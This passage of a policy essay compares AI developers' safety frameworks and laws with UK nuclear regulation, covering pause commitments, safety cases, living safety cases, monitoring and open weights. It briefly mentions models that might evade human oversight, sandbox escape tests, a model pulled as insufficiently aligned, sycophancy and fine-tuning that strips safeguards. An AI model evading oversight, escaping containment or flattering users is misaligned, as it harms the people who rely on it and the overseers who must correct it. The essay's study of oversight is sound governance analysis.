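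Most of the frameworks barely dealt with change after release. Anthropic and Microsoft scored best, with 50% each, on how fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar enhancements affect the assessment of a model, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft had promised to test again at least every six months to check for progress in such enhancements. Seven companies also scored 10% or less on how often they would test, and ten scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of bringing out its abilities.

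Commitments to stop were weak too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each. Even so, xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was serious enough. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. Scoring also takes judgement, so small differences between companies mean little.

Anthropic scored 100% for test frequency because its policy at the time set intervals in both months and computing power. It has since replaced that rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in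 public. It must also do so if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

Neither event clearly covers an old public model that becomes more dangerous because of someone else's scaffold. Anthropic would presumably address that in its next regular report. Each report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after one cut-off might not be reported for about seven months. In the illustration, that delay would use up almost all of a fourfold margin if ability grew tenfold a year. Anthropic could still act before it published anything.

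The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether work goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

The largest change is to when Anthropic commits to pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version commits it to delay work in only two situations, both involving a model that could largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models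 can show strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that stops alone leaves the least careful developers to set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a company that stops also loses some of its influence on safety. But it makes a safety decision about one model depend on what rival companies are doing. ONR would not let a licensee run an unsafe reactor just because another operator was about to start a worse one. Anthropic itself says the best solution would be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

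OpenAI's rules are harder to state because the company is changing them. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade human oversight.

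OpenAI has promised to slow or stop systems that it cannot make safe. In September, it also described a test of Astra's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend) that was required before more of its staff could use the model.

Google DeepMind's framework allowed for updates to its safety cases and safeguards if the company decided that monitoring after release showed a need for them. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at 25% or less for its commitment to halt development.

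### What the laws require

The main laws build on these company frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Of the legal texts, the Code is the most relevant to gains after release. Signatories must monitor their models once they are on the market. They also choose what triggers lighter tests, such as the passage of time, more run-time computation or access to new tools.

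Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI applies the European rules. At least every six months, the company considers whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

Under the Code, a signatory may develop or offer a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider if it refuses. These Commission powers are the closest thing in current AI law to ONR's power to shut down a plant.

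Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues used about 1/600 of the computing power needed to reach that threshold, and a new scaffold requires no training. The rule will cover companies that rebuild a model on a large scale, but almost no one who removes its safeguards.

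California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report on it. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A nuclear licensee also classifies its own modifications, but ONR inspects how it does so. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to break, so the law may encourage companies to commit to less.

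New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | Who must act | Whether work must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | In two situations that depend on competitors |
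| OpenAI's frameworks | Six months passing (under EU rules), a change in capability or riskier connections | The company | OpenAI says it will slow or stop work that it cannot make safe |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Monitoring after release, if the company sees a need | The company | No clear commitment |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points that the provider chooses, or signs that its safety report no longer holds | The provider | Yes, if the provider finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also intervene |
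| EU guidelines on modifiers | A modification that uses over a third of the original training compute | Whoever modifies the model | The same as for other providers |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Large developers | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Large developers | The Act sets up no system of permission |

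In almost every row, the company that built the model decides whether something has changed enough to matter. The EU is the only jurisdiction where a public body clearly has the power to order a model off the market, and that body would usually depend on the provider's own reports to know that it should.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, during its pause in training, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for itself and others. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

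The proposal puts a gate where the incidents of 2026 suggest one belongs. It applies to continuing a run as well as starting one. Like operators bringing a reactor up to full power, a developer could therefore stop at several points and compare the model's behaviour with the predictions in the last safety case.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Claims about a model's goals or abilities after more training are the hardest to support. Claims about containment are easier, since engineers can test a sandbox before the run begins. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

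By November OpenAI had put part of this into effect. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It relies more on alignment in the later stages, when the model has wider access.

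OpenAI has also continued the escape tests it ran during the pause, using teams of its strongest models. Repeating these tests is useful because the attackers improve along with the models that the system has to contain. The tests can still miss a weakness that only the next model would find.

These reviews are the closest thing to nuclear hold points that any AI company has described, and OpenAI says they slow its releases. But OpenAI conducts them itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

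A refusal also leaves the developer free to try again. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions, according to reporting quoted by thezvi. That is reasonable, since engineers fix faulty nuclear plants too. But each new version needs a new assessment, because further training may correct one fault and introduce another.

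Outside evaluators could make such reviews more credible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could see training records and internal systems that ordinary testers never see. METR says outsiders need this sort of access.

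The pledges are voluntary. An evaluator with access can report a problem but has no authority to stop the developer, whereas an ONR inspector works for a body that can forbid the next step. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Common standards would make safety cases easier to compare, but a body that the largest developers set up would have to prove its independence.

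### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but an AI system may soon differ from the description. Some researchers therefore propose a living safety case, which the developer updates as new evidence arrives. Buhl and colleagues built a simple version into their example by including a margin for a year of gains.

Lee and colleagues go further, describing software that would link each claim in a safety case to test and monitoring results and revise the case whenever those results changed. A government body or accredited reviewer would use a second tool to check that the evidence was genuine and complete. A public registry would keep each approved version of the case so auditors could see what had changed.

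Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with computer attacks. If a new way of asking cuts that to 80%, the software would mark the claim as false, along with every conclusion that depended on it. The developer would know at once which part of its argument had failed, instead of finding out at the next review. Reviews every ten years, as at UK nuclear sites, would be far too slow here.

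A living safety case detects only changes that somebody has decided to measure. For example, a safety case built on OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update would have stayed valid while users complained about sycophancy. Software may also keep the document current without anyone thinking about whether the argument still makes sense, which would worsen the false assurance that critics already see in safety cases.

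Some organisations build on another company's model, such as a government department that uses one to help assess tenders. Such an organisation could keep its safety case current only if the supplier announced updates or let it stay on the old version until it had tested the new one.

### Rules for companies, system builders and cloud providers

If a model's abilities keep changing, a regulator might do better to supervise the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The regulator would look at how a company makes decisions, who can object to them and how it handles warnings. Stronger versions of this approach would require the company to register or obtain a licence.

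Goemans and colleagues see this as a foundation for other rules. For instance, a company could have a standing policy that any product that lets a model reason for much longer needs an extra review, even if the model itself is old. Supervision of this kind might also have helped in July 2026, when two groups at OpenAI each knew part of what its agents had been doing, which no test of a single model would have revealed.

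UK nuclear regulation already works partly this way, since ONR licenses the organisation that runs a site and also sets hold points. An AI regulator that only inspected a company's procedures would have no set point at which to say no, so company-level rules seem better as an addition to gates than as a replacement.

A second set of duties could fall on companies that build products around other people's models. Goemans and colleagues would focus these duties on the few companies whose products are much more capable than the underlying model, especially in programming, AI research or computer security. Those companies would test their own systems and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The underlying model's developer could help by explaining what its tests covered and where they fell short.

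Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, could also look for danger. Goemans and colleagues consider three methods:

- checking who their customers are
- scanning a limited part of what customers do for signs of misuse
- watching for unusual patterns of computing, such as a sudden surge in run-time computation

The methods work best together. A surge alone may mean only that a customer is busy, but a surge combined with a warning about dangerous content could justify a closer look, unless the customer is known to do legitimate work of that kind.

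Critics object to these ideas on grounds of cost, feasibility and privacy.

Monitoring is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the 20% monitoring overhead on to customers. The company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overall bill is unknown. It has also said that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays". A small developer might not be able to afford the monitoring or the security, and licences could protect large companies from new competitors.

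One reply is to reserve the costly duties for the most capable models. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a group of similar models, and that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. The alternative can also be expensive, as OpenAI's 11-day pause must have been.

Feasibility is a stronger objection. There are many system builders, and a regulator would struggle to find the few that matter. Company-level rules can turn into box-ticking. Cloud providers may be unable to detect misuse if attackers need no more computing power than ordinary customers. Goemans and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that regulators should prepare now because regulatory systems take years to build and waiting until rules for individual models had clearly failed would be risky. This argument justifies research and trials, but it does not show that any particular scheme will work.

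Privacy is the hardest problem for cloud providers. Companies rent computers expecting that the provider won't read their data, and the law often forbids it to. Critics have argued that even identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Automated systems could keep only the records that match a very specific warning sign, and new forms of encrypted computing might one day allow checks that don't expose the data. Goemans and colleagues themselves doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. For now, the developer of a closed model is much better placed to watch for misuse, because it already handles every request.

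### Which devices work for open weights

Most of these devices assume that somebody still controls the model. Once its weights are public, nobody does.

| Device | Model that the developer runs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Works, and the developer can restore it with new safeguards | Works only in the decision to publish |
| Repeat tests and triggers | Can lead to new safeguards or withdrawal | Can only warn people |
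| Control of modifications | Works for the developer's own changes and its fine-tuning service | Fails |
| Monitoring of use | Works, though users can disguise what they are doing | Fails on private computers; cloud providers might see a little |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Works | Fails for copies that people have already downloaded |

The margin therefore has to be much larger for open weights. A closed model's margin only has to last until the next test, but an open model's margin has to cover every gain that anyone will make for as long as people use the model. In the illustration, a model whose ability triples each year would need a margin of about 240 to stay below a threshold for five years. No developer could show such a margin with present tests, though growth would probably slow long before then. A worst-case fine-tuning test helps to set the starting point, but it cannot show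 how much to allow for later years.

Company-level rules cover the developer before it publishes the weights, but not the people who alter the model afterwards. Rules for system builders cover businesses that sell products based on open models, but do little to constrain an anonymous user with a rented computer.

Open models are still worth retesting. If a test shows that an old model has become good at finding software flaws, defenders can use the model to find and repair the flaws first. The result can also inform the decision whether to publish the next model. Goemans and colleagues recommend protections that do not depend on controlling a model, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Such screening works equally well whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. The US government has adopted a similar rule for researchers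 who receive federal money.
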